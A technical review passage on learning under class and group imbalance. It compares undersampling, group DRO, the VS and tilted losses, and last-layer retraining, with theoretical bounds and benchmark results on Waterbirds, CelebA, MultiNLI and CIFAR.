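Raising the overlap from 0.01 to 0.5 triples the effective sample size but lowers the bound by only about a third, because the bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of that size.

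The upper bound for undersampling is still C/n_min^(1/3), whatever the overlap. It matches the lower bound, up to a constant, when τ is well below n_min/n_maj, which is 0.1 here. With more overlap, a method that uses all the majority examples may do better. If the groups are identical, undersampling discards useful data.

### How far the worst case applies

The theorems cover one-dimensional inputs, and the worst case requires many more examples when inputs have more dimensions. With d dimensions there are K^d cells instead of K bins, so by the same counting argument the worst case requires about K^(d+2) examples. Halving the error then takes 2^(d+2) times as many examples, which is 4,096 times as many for ten dimensions. A photograph has thousands of dimensions, yet networks learn useful rules from a few thousand photographs, so real images must have much more structure than worst-case data.

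Undersampling is also not always the best method in practice. Chatterji and colleagues collected results on six benchmarks. On four, undersampling was the best method or within about three points of it. It was six points behind the best method on imbalanced CIFAR-100 and nine behind on MultiNLI, so other methods benefited from the majority data there. Still, when the researchers added images to a dataset of cats and dogs, new minority images helped much more than new majority ones.

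*Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (Xia and Klusowski, 2026) gives bounds for more general models. It studies methods that add copied or artificial minority examples until the classes are balanced. The excess loss is at most the usual error from training on balanced data plus an error from estimating the minority's distribution. For models with a fixed number of parameters, the estimation error can fall with the inverse square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times the data instead of eight.

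The error in estimating the minority still depends on the number of real minority examples. Copying them adds no information, and artificial examples can make the error bound worse. SMOTE, a popular method that creates new examples by altering real ones, adds a term of order n_min^(−1/d) to the bound, where n_min is the number of minority examples and d is the number of features. With ten features, going from 100 to 1,000 minority examples lowers this term only from 0.63 to 0.50. Undersampling has guarantees similar to those for copying, up to logarithmic factors.

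### Why a better loss doesn't replace minority data

When weighting the training examples loses its effect, the data may still contain enough information to learn a better classifier, and training with a loss that changes the margins can produce it.

Chatterji and colleagues construct two minority distributions that require opposite predictions for some inputs but produce samples too similar to tell the distributions apart reliably. Any method will usually return similar classifiers in both cases, so it must do badly in at least one, whatever loss, weights, margins and stopping point it uses.

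The guarantees for the improved losses also depend on the amount of minority data. In the error bound of Wang and colleagues, the sample size appears as n/r, where n is the total number of examples and r is the ratio of majority to minority examples. With 100 minority examples, n/r is 110 if there are 1,000 majority examples and 100.01 if there are a million, so the extra majority data don't improve the bound.

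The guarantee for bilevel group DRO depends on the size of the smallest group in the held-out data. With four groups, 100 possible sets of weights and 100 held-out examples in the smallest group, the bound of Martinez Gil and colleagues guarantees with 95% confidence that the worst-case error on new data is at most 21 percentage points higher than on the held-out data. Halving this margin takes four times as many examples from that group.

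Other knowledge can partly replace minority examples. On Waterbirds, 4,555 training images show a bird on its usual background and 240 show one on the other background. The two sets hardly overlap when the images are described by their pixels, and the formula for N gives about 480. If the images are described only by the bird, the sets are almost identical, since about 23% of the birds in each are waterbirds, so the overlap is close to 1 and N is about 4,795.

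A network can benefit from this only if its features describe the bird and ignore the background. The dataset's main evidence for separating the two is the same 240 images. Pretraining on large datasets, which Zhai and colleagues suggest as one way to improve the starting point, could supply such features from other images.

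## The original experiments and their results

According to the theory, group DRO should do no better than minimising the average loss (ERM) once a network fits all its training data, unless something keeps the losses above zero. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on the three datasets they had prepared. They trained a pretrained image-recognition network, ResNet50, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and a pretrained language model, BERT, on MultiNLI. They tuned the step size for ERM and used the same one for group DRO, so this choice favoured ERM if it favoured either method.

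### Group DRO with and without extra regularisation

The first models had only the usual regularisation, such as a weak penalty on large parameters in ResNet50. They trained for 300 passes through Waterbirds, 50 through CelebA and 20 through MultiNLI, and by the end they classified at least 99% of every group's training examples correctly. A second set of image models had a far stronger penalty. A third set stopped training early, after one pass through the images or three through the sentences.

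| Dataset | Regularisation | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | usual | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| Waterbirds | strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 95.7% | 96.6% |
| Waterbirds | early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.8% | 93.2% |
| CelebA | usual | 41.1% | 41.1% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| CelebA | strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% | 95.8% | 93.5% |
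| CelebA | early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| MultiNLI | usual | 65.7% | 66.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| MultiNLI | early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

The CelebA results fit the theory closely. With the usual regularisation, ERM and group DRO both scored 41.1% on the worst group, or 74 of the 180 blond men in the test set. With early stopping, ERM classified 45 correctly and group DRO 159. That difference is too large to be sampling error. On MultiNLI, too, group DRO had almost no advantage over ERM without early stopping.

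On Waterbirds, however, group DRO scored 16.9 points higher than ERM without any extra regularisation, although both models classified every training image correctly. Sagawa and colleagues report no improvement in the unregularised setting and don't discuss the Waterbirds figure. The gain is probably real, because Kini and colleagues later found one of about seven points, averaged over ten runs of 300 passes each. The group weights may have influenced the model even after it fit every training image, because cross-entropy never quite reaches zero. Group DRO can therefore help without extra regularisation, but in the original experiments it did much better with regularisation on all three datasets.

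Regularisation helped by narrowing the gap between training and test accuracy within each group. On CelebA, the ordinary model's worst-group accuracy was 99.9% in training and 41.1% at test time. With a strong penalty, group DRO reached 93.4% in training and 86.7% at test time. When accuracy carries over to new images in this way, raising the worst group's training accuracy also raises its test accuracy. ERM is not designed to raise worst-group accuracy. Under the same penalty, its worst-group training accuracy on CelebA was only 40.4%, because the model could no longer fit every example and fitted the rare group poorly.

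Regularisation therefore made ERM worse on the small groups, so the widest gaps in the table are partly due to a weakened baseline. The 6.7% for ERM on Waterbirds comes from a network trained on each image only once. Group DRO's best result is higher than the best ERM result in the table by 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI.

The evidence for text comes from early stopping alone. Sagawa and colleagues tried seven penalty strengths on BERT, and worst-group accuracy with each was similar to or lower than it was with no penalty. They also caution that early stopping is hard to study rigorously, because the group losses have not yet settled when training ends.

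### Adjusting for group size and using the wrong attribute

The adjustment for group size, which adds C/√n_g to each group's loss, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% in models with a strong penalty. Average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%, a difference of two photographs if blond men were still the worst group.

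In another CelebA test, Sagawa and colleagues replaced sex in the training data with whether the person wore lipstick and four attributes that had no known link to hair colour, such as glasses and smiling. Combined with the hair-colour label, these five attributes made 64 groups. Group DRO scored 78.9% on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the sex attribute and 37.8% for ERM. Lipstick is a close substitute for sex in photographs of celebrities, so the test covers a mild case of missing the relevant attribute.

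### Group DRO compared with importance weighting

Group DRO needs group labels, and importance weighting is a simpler method that uses the same labels. Sagawa and colleagues compared the two, implementing importance weighting by drawing training examples from every group equally often. For each objective, they chose when to stop training based on worst-group accuracy on validation data. On the image datasets, they also searched over three penalty strengths.

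| Dataset | Test accuracy | ERM | Importance weighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | worst group | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Waterbirds | average | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | worst group | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| CelebA | average | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | worst group | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |
| MultiNLI | average | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |

On the two image datasets, importance weighting achieved more than 85% of the improvement over ERM that group DRO did. Group DRO scored 3.4 points higher than importance weighting on Waterbirds and 5.6 points higher on CelebA. If the sampling errors of the two methods are independent, these differences are about 2.0 and 1.5 standard errors. The published standard errors reflect only the size of the test groups, not the variation between training runs.

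The size adjustment also complicates the Waterbirds comparison. Only group DRO can use it, and Sagawa and colleagues limited the search to one penalty strength to avoid giving group DRO too many extra attempts. But without the adjustment, group DRO scored 84.6% with a strong penalty and 86.0% with early stopping, both below the 88.0% for importance weighting. Those two models had not gone through the full search, so we can't tell how much of group DRO's 3.4-point lead comes from the adjustment rather than from minimising the largest loss.

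MultiNLI gives the clearest evidence for group DRO itself, which scored 12.9 points higher than importance weighting (about six standard errors) without the size adjustment. Importance weighting scored slightly lower than ERM. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that equal sampling put too much emphasis on the rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO avoids this because it lowers a group's weight relative to the others once that group's loss falls below theirs.

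Compared with ERM, group DRO lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points on Waterbirds, 2.0 on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI. Importance weighting lowered it by 1.9, 2.0 and 1.6 points, respectively.

### The VS loss on rare classes

Kini and colleagues first tested the VS loss on imbalanced CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, at the common imbalance ratio of 100 to 1. In the long-tailed versions, class sizes fall exponentially from the largest to the smallest. In the step versions, half of the classes keep all their images and the other half keep one hundredth. The network was ResNet-32, a smaller network from the same family as ResNet50. The table gives accuracy on a balanced test set, averaged over five runs.

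| Loss | CIFAR-10, long-tailed | CIFAR-10, step | CIFAR-100, long-tailed | CIFAR-100, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.94% | 62.69% | 38.82% | 39.49% |
| Weighted cross-entropy | 72.6% | 67.3% | 40.5% | 40.1% |
| Margin loss with late importance weights | 77.03% | 76.92% | 42.04% | 45.36% |
| CDT loss (multipliers only) | 79.55% | 73.26% | 42.57% | 44.12% |
| LA loss (shifts only) | 80.81% | 78.23% | 42.87% | 45.69% |
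| VS loss (both) | 80.82% | 79.10% | 43.52% | 46.53% |

The VS loss scored between 4.7 and 16.4 points higher than ordinary cross-entropy. Its lead over the LA loss was much smaller, at 0.01, 0.87, 0.65 and 0.84 points in the columns from left to right. The 95% confidence intervals of the VS and LA losses overlap in every column except the last.

Even in the last column, the comparison gives the VS loss an advantage. Kini and colleagues tuned the settings on the same test images they used for the final results. The LA and CDT losses each had one number to tune, and the VS loss had two. Both simpler losses are also special cases of the VS loss, so a search that includes their settings can't rank it lower on the images used for tuning, apart from random variation between runs. The researchers acknowledge this. A lead of less than one point is therefore weak evidence that the VS loss would do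 better than the simpler losses on new images. Tuning on the test set is much less likely to explain the large gains over cross-entropy, which the LA loss shares.

The results for two of the baselines, the margin loss with and without late weights, come from the earlier paper by Cao and colleagues. Their training differed slightly because it also normalised the network's last layer.

Kini and colleagues attribute part of the VS loss's success to faster training. In their CIFAR-10 test, adding a shift to the multipliers raised training accuracy after 200 passes from about 93% to about 97%. But that shift was −0.5 times the logarithm of the class frequency, while the results in the table used positive factors, from 0.5 to 1.5, so the test doesn't explain why those settings worked well.

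### The VS loss on Waterbirds

To test the losses on groups, Kini and colleagues trained ResNet50 on Waterbirds for 300 epochs and evaluated the final model. They set the exponent γ to 0.3 without tuning it. They used each loss both on its own and inside the group DRO algorithm. The table gives means and standard deviations over ten runs. The gap is the symmetric equal-opportunity gap, in percentage points.

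| Loss | Worst group, alone | Worst group, with group DRO | Gap, alone | Gap, with group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 68.1% ± 2.2 | 75.2% ± 2.1 | 25.3 | 16.3 |
| LA loss | 70.1% ± 2.6 | 74.3% ± 2.5 | 24.0 | 16.3 |
| CDT loss | 75.4% ± 2.2 | 79.9% ± 1.5 | 18.5 | 11.7 |
| VS loss | 76.7% ± 2.3 | 78.9% ± 1.0 | 18.1 | 11.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the multipliers, as the theory for linear classifiers predicts for long training. Adding shifts raised worst-group accuracy by about one point in one case and lowered it by about one point in the other. The VS loss alone was 8.6 points better than cross-entropy, a clear difference over ten runs. Combining it with group DRO added another 2.2 points and reduced the gap from 18.1 to 11.8.

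All these figures are far below the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for group DRO on the same dataset. The main difference is regularisation. Their group DRO model scored 76.9% after 300 passes with the usual penalty, close to the 75.2% in the table above. A strong penalty raised it to 84.6%, the size adjustment to 90.5%, and a wider search over settings to 91.4%.

Kini and colleagues compared the methods in the terminal phase of training, where group DRO is weakest and the VS loss has the strongest theoretical support. The two methods did about equally well on the worst group. The researchers didn't test the VS loss with a strong penalty or early stopping, so an engineer who is free to regularise can't use the experiment to choose between the methods.

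This comparison also left out importance weighting and undersampling. In a separate test, Kini and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to features from a pretrained network, using the group-sensitive SVM that the VS loss approaches in the limit. An ordinary SVM trained on only 56 images from each group had a lower worst-group error than the group-sensitive SVM, but its overall error was more than three times as high. Better-tuned margins might lower the group-sensitive SVM's worst-group error without this increase in overall error, but the researchers left that to future work.

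### The tilted loss on rare classes

Li and colleagues tested the tilted loss on a wide range of problems, but none involved classification with a known spurious correlation. In their tests of minority accuracy, the minority groups were rare classes.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues used the tilted loss to train a network to tell handwritten 4s from 9s when one digit was much rarer in the training data. With a tilt of 100 across the two classes, the network's final accuracy was similar to or higher than that of the competing methods. The strongest competitor learned a weight for every example from a small balanced validation set and needed three gradient calculations per step. The tilted loss didn't need the validation set or the extra gradient calculations. Li and colleagues published these results only as a graph, so small differences are hard to judge.

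The more detailed results come from HIV-1, a biological dataset of 6,590 examples with 160 features each. It has one rare example for every four common ones. To make the problem harder, Li and colleagues removed rare examples until the ratio was 1 to 20, and in some tests they shuffled 30% of the labels at random. They trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, and averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

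The table gives accuracy on the rare class. The third column shows the best competing method in the original paper, and the fourth shows HAR, a 2021 method that adapts the strength of regularisation to noisy and rare examples. Li and colleagues added HAR to the comparison in their 2023 paper.

| Data | ERM | Best original competitor | HAR | Tilted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 82.2% | 84.4% | 84.2% | 84.0% |
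| 1 to 20 | 50.3% | 80.6% | 81.7% | 83.6% |
| 1 to 4, shuffled labels | 65.6% | 73.2% | 87.0% | 85.2% |
| 1 to 20, shuffled labels | 24.0% | 56.5% | 80.0% | 77.8% |

With clean labels and a ratio of 1 to 20, the tilted loss improved on ERM by 33 points. The best original competitor was focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the model already classifies confidently. It came within three points of the tilted loss. Both results have standard errors of about two points, so the difference between them is not reliable.

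An even simpler alternative is to train an ordinary model and then change its decision threshold, the probability at which it switches from predicting one class to the other. On the original data, the tilted loss with a tilt of 50 was 91.7% accurate on the rare class and 92.5% on the common one. When Li and colleagues moved an ordinary model's threshold to 0.26, it scored 91.6% and 91.7%, so nearly all of the improvement was available without a new loss. They reported no such comparison for the ratio of 1 to 20, where the tilted loss had its largest gains, so it is unclear how much of the 33 points a different threshold would have achieved.

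### Rare classes with wrong labels

The tilted loss had its largest advantage over the original competitors when the data had both shuffled labels and imbalanced classes. Li and colleagues used the two-level version here, with a tilt of −2 within each class to reduce the influence of wrong labels and a tilt of 5 or 10 across the classes. At a ratio of 1 to 20, rare-class accuracy rose from 24.0% to 77.8%, while focal loss reached 56.5%. HAR scored about two points higher than the tilted loss on the rare class, within the margin of error, but its overall accuracy was lower (86.7% compared with 90.0%).

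In the 2023 paper, Li and colleagues tested systematic label errors, which are harder to handle than random ones. They swapped 40% of the labels between similar CIFAR-10 classes, such as cats and dogs, and kept only 10% of the images in those classes. The tilted loss reached 58.5% accuracy on the affected classes, compared with 52.9% for ERM and 63.5% for HAR. On the other classes, its accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 94.4% for ERM, while HAR was almost as accurate as ERM. However, HAR has to train the network twice, whereas the tilted loss took no longer than ERM.

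### Tilting across devices

In one experiment, the groups were sensors rather than classes. The experiment used federated learning, which trains a shared model on many devices without collecting their data in one place. Li and colleagues applied a tilt of 0.1 to the average losses of 23 sensors that recorded vehicles. Accuracy on the worst tenth of the sensors rose from 42.1% to 70.7%, while average accuracy stayed at 85.3%. An existing method designed for this purpose reached 70.4%.

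All of these tests applied the positive tilt to the losses of classes or devices whose membership was known. Li and colleagues used positive tilts on individual examples only in small illustrations with artificial data. Their experiments therefore provide almost no evidence on whether the tilted loss can help a rare group within a class when nobody has labelled the groups, which is its most distinctive potential use.

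### Tuning and validation data

The strongest results for group DRO depend on validation data with group labels. In Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues also made the validation set more balanced than the training set by placing half of each kind of bird on each background. The validation set therefore has more than 100 waterbirds on land among about 1,200 images, while the training set has 56 among four times as many images. The researchers warn that tuning would be harder and noisier if the validation data were as skewed as the training data, as they usually are in practice.

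An engineer with those extra labelled examples could also train on them. The experiments don't test whether that would help the worst group more than using them to choose the penalty, the stopping point and the size adjustment.

Researchers who introduce a method also decide how thoroughly to tune the methods they compare it with. Idrissi and colleagues later got 85.5% from ERM on Waterbirds. Against that baseline, group DRO's lead would have been about 6 points instead of 28.

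Each original comparison keeps the data and network the same and changes the objective, so a difference as large as that between 45 and 159 correct answers out of 180 is good evidence that the objective can affect accuracy. Differences of a few points are much harder to interpret, because tuning can also produce them. The results don't show how the three methods rank, because no paper tested all three on the same data.

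## Experiments that vary the data, the model size and the layers trained

Chatterji and colleagues trained networks with all three objectives on one task to find out which extra images raise accuracy, rather than which objective is best. Their theorem for rare classes predicts that extra examples help only if they come from the minority class. The theorem concerns worst-case data with a single feature, so the experiment checks the prediction on photographs.

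### Adding cats or dogs

The task was to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 images. The researchers started with 2,500 cats and 500 dogs and held out 20% for validation, which left 2,000 cats and 400 dogs for training. They then enlarged the training set by adding only dogs, only cats, or five cats for every dog. On each training set, they trained a convolutional network from random starting parameters for up to 800 passes, using the validation data to decide when to stop. The test set had 1,000 images of each animal, and the results are averages over five random seeds.

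With importance-weighted cross-entropy and with an importance-weighted VS loss, adding only dogs raised test accuracy by about six points, while adding only cats left it unchanged or lowered it. Adding both raised accuracy by less than two points more than adding only dogs. The tilted loss, with t = 2, and group DRO showed similar trends, though Chatterji and colleagues published those results only as graphs.

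Adding dog images gives the network more information about dogs but also makes the classes more balanced, and either change could explain the six-point rise in accuracy. The third way of adding images separates these effects by adding five cats for every dog, which keeps the ratio at 5 to 1. Accuracy still rose at least as much, so the number of dog images mattered more than the ratio.

The experiment suggests that none of the objectives removes the need for minority data, but it covers only one pair of classes. The groups are the classes themselves, and there is no spurious attribute. Majority images might help more in Waterbirds than the extra cat images did here, because a network can learn what waterbirds look like on land from photographs of waterbirds on water. The experiment also has no baseline with plain cross-entropy, so it doesn't measure how much any of the objectives helped.

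### Choosing which groups to collect

Minority examples can be expensive to collect, and complete balance may not be necessary. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which group proportions give good results. In their main model, each input has two sets of Gaussian features, one that depends on the label and one that depends on an attribute. For any group proportions, they calculate the linear classifier with the highest accuracy on the training distribution, and then that classifier's accuracy on each group. This gives the balanced accuracy, the average of the group accuracies, as a function of the proportions.

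Balanced accuracy was calculated for 49³ = 117,649 sets of group proportions, with the label and the attribute equally easy to recognise. Four equal groups gave 92.1%. A tenth of the sets reached about 91.8% or more, including some with very unequal groups.

For example, suppose that in an invented version of Waterbirds, 80% of the photographs have a land background, but half of the birds on each background are waterbirds. The four groups then make up 40%, 40%, 10% and 10% of the data. The background doesn't predict the label, so the best classifier in this model ignores it, just as it would if the groups were equal in size.

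Pan and colleagues also derive the gradient of balanced accuracy with respect to the proportions, which gives the change in the mix that raises accuracy fastest. In the invented example the gradient is zero, but an engineer aiming for equal groups would keep collecting birds over water. To use the gradient, an engineer first estimates how well a network's features separate the two labels and the two values of the attribute. In tests on image and text data, following the gradient was more efficient than moving towards equal groups for some starting proportions.

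The calculation assumes that training finds the best classifier for the given proportions, so it leaves out errors from small samples. A dataset with 50 examples in its smallest group gets the same predicted accuracy as one with 5,000 if the proportions are the same. The method can help an engineer decide what share of the data to collect from each group, but not how many examples are enough. The experiment with cats and dogs suggests that the number of examples matters a great deal.

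### Larger models and importance weights

A large model can memorise its minority examples, so a smaller one might classify new minority examples better. Sagawa and colleagues tested this with importance weights in their 2020 paper on overparameterisation. For CelebA, they trained a small image network, ResNet10, and varied its width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed the images through a fixed pretrained network, formed between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of the network's features, and fitted a linear classifier to those combinations.

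| Dataset | Model | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | width 1 | 87.6% | 74.4% |
| CelebA | wide enough to fit every example | 100% | below 40% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random combinations | 82.3% | 73.4% |
| Waterbirds | enough combinations to fit every example | 100% | 57.6% at best |

Larger models had higher average accuracy on both datasets, so an engineer who looked only at average accuracy would have chosen a model that did badly on the minority group.

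Simulations with 3,000 artificial examples reproduced the pattern. The majority groups made up 90% of the data, and the attribute's features were much less noisy than the label's. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the worst-group error of very large models levelled off at around 55%. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the attribute's signal with noise, the largest models did best. Making the majority and minority groups the same size also removed the harm from larger models, so model size was harmful only when the groups were unequal and the attribute was easy to use.

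When the data was undersampled to balance the groups, larger models instead did better both on average and on the worst group. A large network trained on only 3.4% of CelebA classified 84.9% of the worst group correctly, about ten points more than the best small network trained on all the data with importance weights. The two networks had almost the same average accuracy, 88.9% and 88.7%.

### Larger pretrained models

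Under ERM, increasing model size does not reduce worst-group accuracy in this way. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) varied the depth and width of several kinds of image network and of the language model BERT. Among pretrained models, larger ones did better on the worst groups of Waterbirds and MultiNLI, and size made little difference on CelebA. On Waterbirds, a pretrained network with 152 layers had about 18% less worst-group error than one with 18 layers. Among models trained from random starting parameters, size had no clear effect on any dataset.

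*AGRO* (2022), a paper about automatically finding groups with high error, reports that with ERM on MultiNLI, larger and better pretrained models raised both average and worst-group accuracy, but the gap between the two stayed the same.

These findings are compatible with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who also found that ERM did poorly on the worst group regardless of model size. The larger models lost the benefit of the importance weights, which ERM does not use. Pretraining adds a separate benefit, because a larger pretrained model can start with better features.

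None of these experiments varied the size of models trained with group DRO, the VS loss or the tilted loss, so it is still unknown how the advantage of these objectives changes with model size. Pham and colleagues recommend group DRO when group labels are available, but they compared their own ERM models with published group DRO results, which came from one network per dataset. The largest networks in these tests are also far smaller than current language models.

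### Features and the final layer

A network's earlier layers compute features, and its final linear layer combines them into scores. The network may be inaccurate on a minority group because the features don't describe the bird well or because the final layer relies too much on the background.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet50 with ERM on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the label in 50%, 95% or 100% of the images. They tested each network on ordinary photographs and on the same kinds of bird against a plain grey background.

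| Background matches label in training | Worst group, ordinary photographs | Worst class, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell sharply as the correlation became stronger, but accuracy on birds shown against grey hardly changed. Even the network trained without any birds on the wrong background could recognise birds once the background was removed. On ordinary photographs, the background outweighed the bird features the network had detected.

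The network had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so it may have learned about birds from those images. To rule this out, Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from random starting parameters on images whose top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1 and whose bottom half showed something harder to recognise that determined the label. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the networks relied completely on the digit and misclassified every example in the worst test group.

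The researchers then fitted a new linear classifier to the same features, using data in which the digit no longer predicted the label. The new classifier reached high accuracy on the worst group if the bottom half of the image was another digit or a piece of clothing. If the bottom half was a car or a truck and the digit had always matched the label in training, the features lacked much of the information needed. But when the digit matched in only 95% or 99% of the training images, the new classifier came close to the best possible accuracy in every version. This suggests that a few exceptions were enough for the network to learn useful features, even though it did not use them properly.

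### Retraining only the final layer

These results suggest a simple remedy, which is to retrain only the final layer. Kirichenko and colleagues first train a network with ERM, without group labels. They then discard its final layer and use the rest of the network to compute features for a held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group. They fit a new final layer by logistic regression on these features, with a penalty that removes unhelpful features. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the parameters. The only setting to tune is the strength of the penalty.

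On CelebA, this raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%, compared with a published figure of 88.9% for group DRO. It reached 92.9% on Waterbirds and 70.1% on CivilComments, where group DRO reached 91.4% and 69.9%. The gap was largest on MultiNLI, where it reached 74.7% and group DRO reached 77.7%.

Last-layer retraining needs group labels only for the held-out set. CelebA's validation set contains 182 blond men and its training set 1,387, so retraining the final layer well took far fewer labelled examples than training the whole network with group DRO. In Waterbirds, the validation set has more waterbirds on land than the training set. Last-layer retraining learned from those extra images, whereas group DRO used them only for tuning, which may explain why last-layer retraining did slightly better on Waterbirds.

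Kirichenko and colleagues argue that engineers who have held-out examples with group labels should train on them rather than use them only to choose settings. Their results support this, at least for training the final layer, for which a few hundred examples can be enough.

### Does group DRO learn better features?

If last-layer retraining can match group DRO, group DRO may also mainly improve the final layer. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tested this by training networks with ERM and with group DRO, then retraining the final layer of both on the same balanced data. If group DRO had learned better features, its networks should still have been clearly more accurate.

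The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after retraining. The group DRO networks were trained with early stopping. FMOW is a set of satellite images with 62 classes of building or land use, grouped by region of the world. CivilComments has four groups here instead of the usual 16, so its figures aren't comparable with those above.

| Dataset | ERM | ERM, retrained | Group DRO | Group DRO, retrained |
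|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9% | 91.1% | 90.7% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 44.0% | 89.4% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| FMOW | 31.4% | 41.6% | 33.1% | 42.5% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| CivilComments | 61.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 77.3% |

Before retraining, group DRO was ahead of ERM on every dataset, by as much as 47 points on CelebA. After retraining, the two were within two points of each other on every dataset, and ERM was slightly ahead on two. Retraining did little for the group DRO networks, whose final layers were already about as good as ones fitted to balanced data. The exception was FMOW, where the held-out images were more recent than the training images and closer in time to the test images.

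The same test helps to explain why group DRO needs early stopping. Without early stopping, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 66.3%, but retraining the final layer raised it to 90.4%. The features still contained the necessary information late in training, but the final layer had stopped using it well. Penalties on large parameters seem to work in a similar way. When Izmailov and colleagues trained ERM networks on CelebA with no penalty, worst-group accuracy was about five points lower than with the best penalty. After final-layer retraining, the network trained with no penalty had the highest worst-group accuracy.

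Pretraining limits what we can conclude from Waterbirds and CelebA. Izmailov and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet50 that had never been trained on Waterbirds, fitted only a final layer, and reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group. This leaves little to gain from training the earlier layers by any method, and they warn against using Waterbirds as the main measure of feature learning. A larger pretrained network reached 88.3% on CelebA in the same way. FMOW is a better test because its satellite images look very different from the photographs used in pretraining. On FMOW, the features from ERM and group DRO were about equally good.

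The answer is less certain for text. Group DRO scored 73.5% on MultiNLI in this comparison but 77.7% in the original experiments. A better-tuned version might have kept a lead of a few points after retraining. That lead could come from better features or from having more training examples with group labels. Overall, the evidence still favours the view that group DRO mainly learns a better final layer. Izmailov and colleagues didn't test the VS loss or the tilted loss.

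The choice of pretrained network mattered more than the choice of objective. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, all with ERM. The networks with the highest average accuracy also tended to have the highest worst-group accuracy after retraining, and the best reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. The Waterbirds result may be partly due to pretraining data that already included many of the same kinds of bird.

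Last-layer retraining can only use information that reaches the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that a network can discard useful attributes before that layer. They fitted a classifier to selected features from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. The last layer's features may therefore omit some of what the network has learned about the minority groups.

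### Why retraining can work on unbalanced data

Last-layer retraining sometimes helps even when the groups in the held-out data have not been balanced. In December 2025, Hill and colleagues tested two explanations for this.

One hypothesis involved neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class move towards the class average. The final layer would fit majority examples best because they dominate that average. The features of held-out examples don't collapse, so retraining the final layer on them could lead gradient descent to an SVM that treats the groups more evenly.

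The evidence went against this explanation. On Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, the features had not collapsed even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The retrained final layer was also still far from the SVM after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's smallest margin on the held-out data predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

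The slow convergence to the SVM also matters for the VS loss, because its main theorem describes the same kind of limit. Hill and colleagues used ordinary cross-entropy, but if training with the VS loss converges equally slowly, the loss's weights and shifts will still matter in practice.

The second explanation was that the held-out data are more balanced than they seem. To test it, Hill and colleagues removed examples so that each minority group was between 5% and 100% of the size of the majority group in its class. They varied this ratio separately for the training data and the held-out data, keeping the amount of data in each stage constant. Retraining gave significant gains over ERM only when the held-out data were more balanced than the training data, and it did harm when they were less balanced. With the datasets' natural proportions and without any balancing, it was never clearly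 better than ERM.

Earlier successes fit this explanation. In some, researchers balanced the classes, which also makes the groups more equal in size if the rare groups are in the rare class. In others, they used the Waterbirds validation set, which has a more even mix of groups than the training set.

Automatic feature reweighting balances the groups less directly. It weights each held-out example in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the ERM model gave the correct class and γ is a positive number chosen by the engineer. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.22 counts 11 times as much as one with p = 0.82. This resembles tilting the loss by example, except that the weights stay fixed while the final layer trains. The method raises the weight of a rare group without using the group labels of the training examples, if the ERM model does badly on that group.

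Retraining the final layer could also correct some problems from the first stage of training. On CelebA, ERM with extra weight on the rare class had very low worst-group accuracy. Retraining on class-balanced data raised that accuracy to about the level of the best class-balanced ERM model. On MultiNLI, whose classes are already balanced, ERM did better than every version of retraining without group labels.

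### Rescaling the scores after training

An ERM model may not need a new final layer to match group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA. In a 2025 experiment, rescaling a trained ERM model's outputs without changing its parameters raised its worst-group accuracy from 34.5% to 87.6%, compared with 87.3% for group DRO.

With two classes, multiplying one class's predicted probability by a constant moves the decision threshold. If the constant is 4, for example, the model predicts "blond" whenever the probability of blond hair is above 20%. Only 15% of the people in CelebA's training set are blond, so an ERM model tends to miss blond hair, most often in men. A lower threshold raises accuracy on both blond men and blond women but causes more errors on people with other hair colours.

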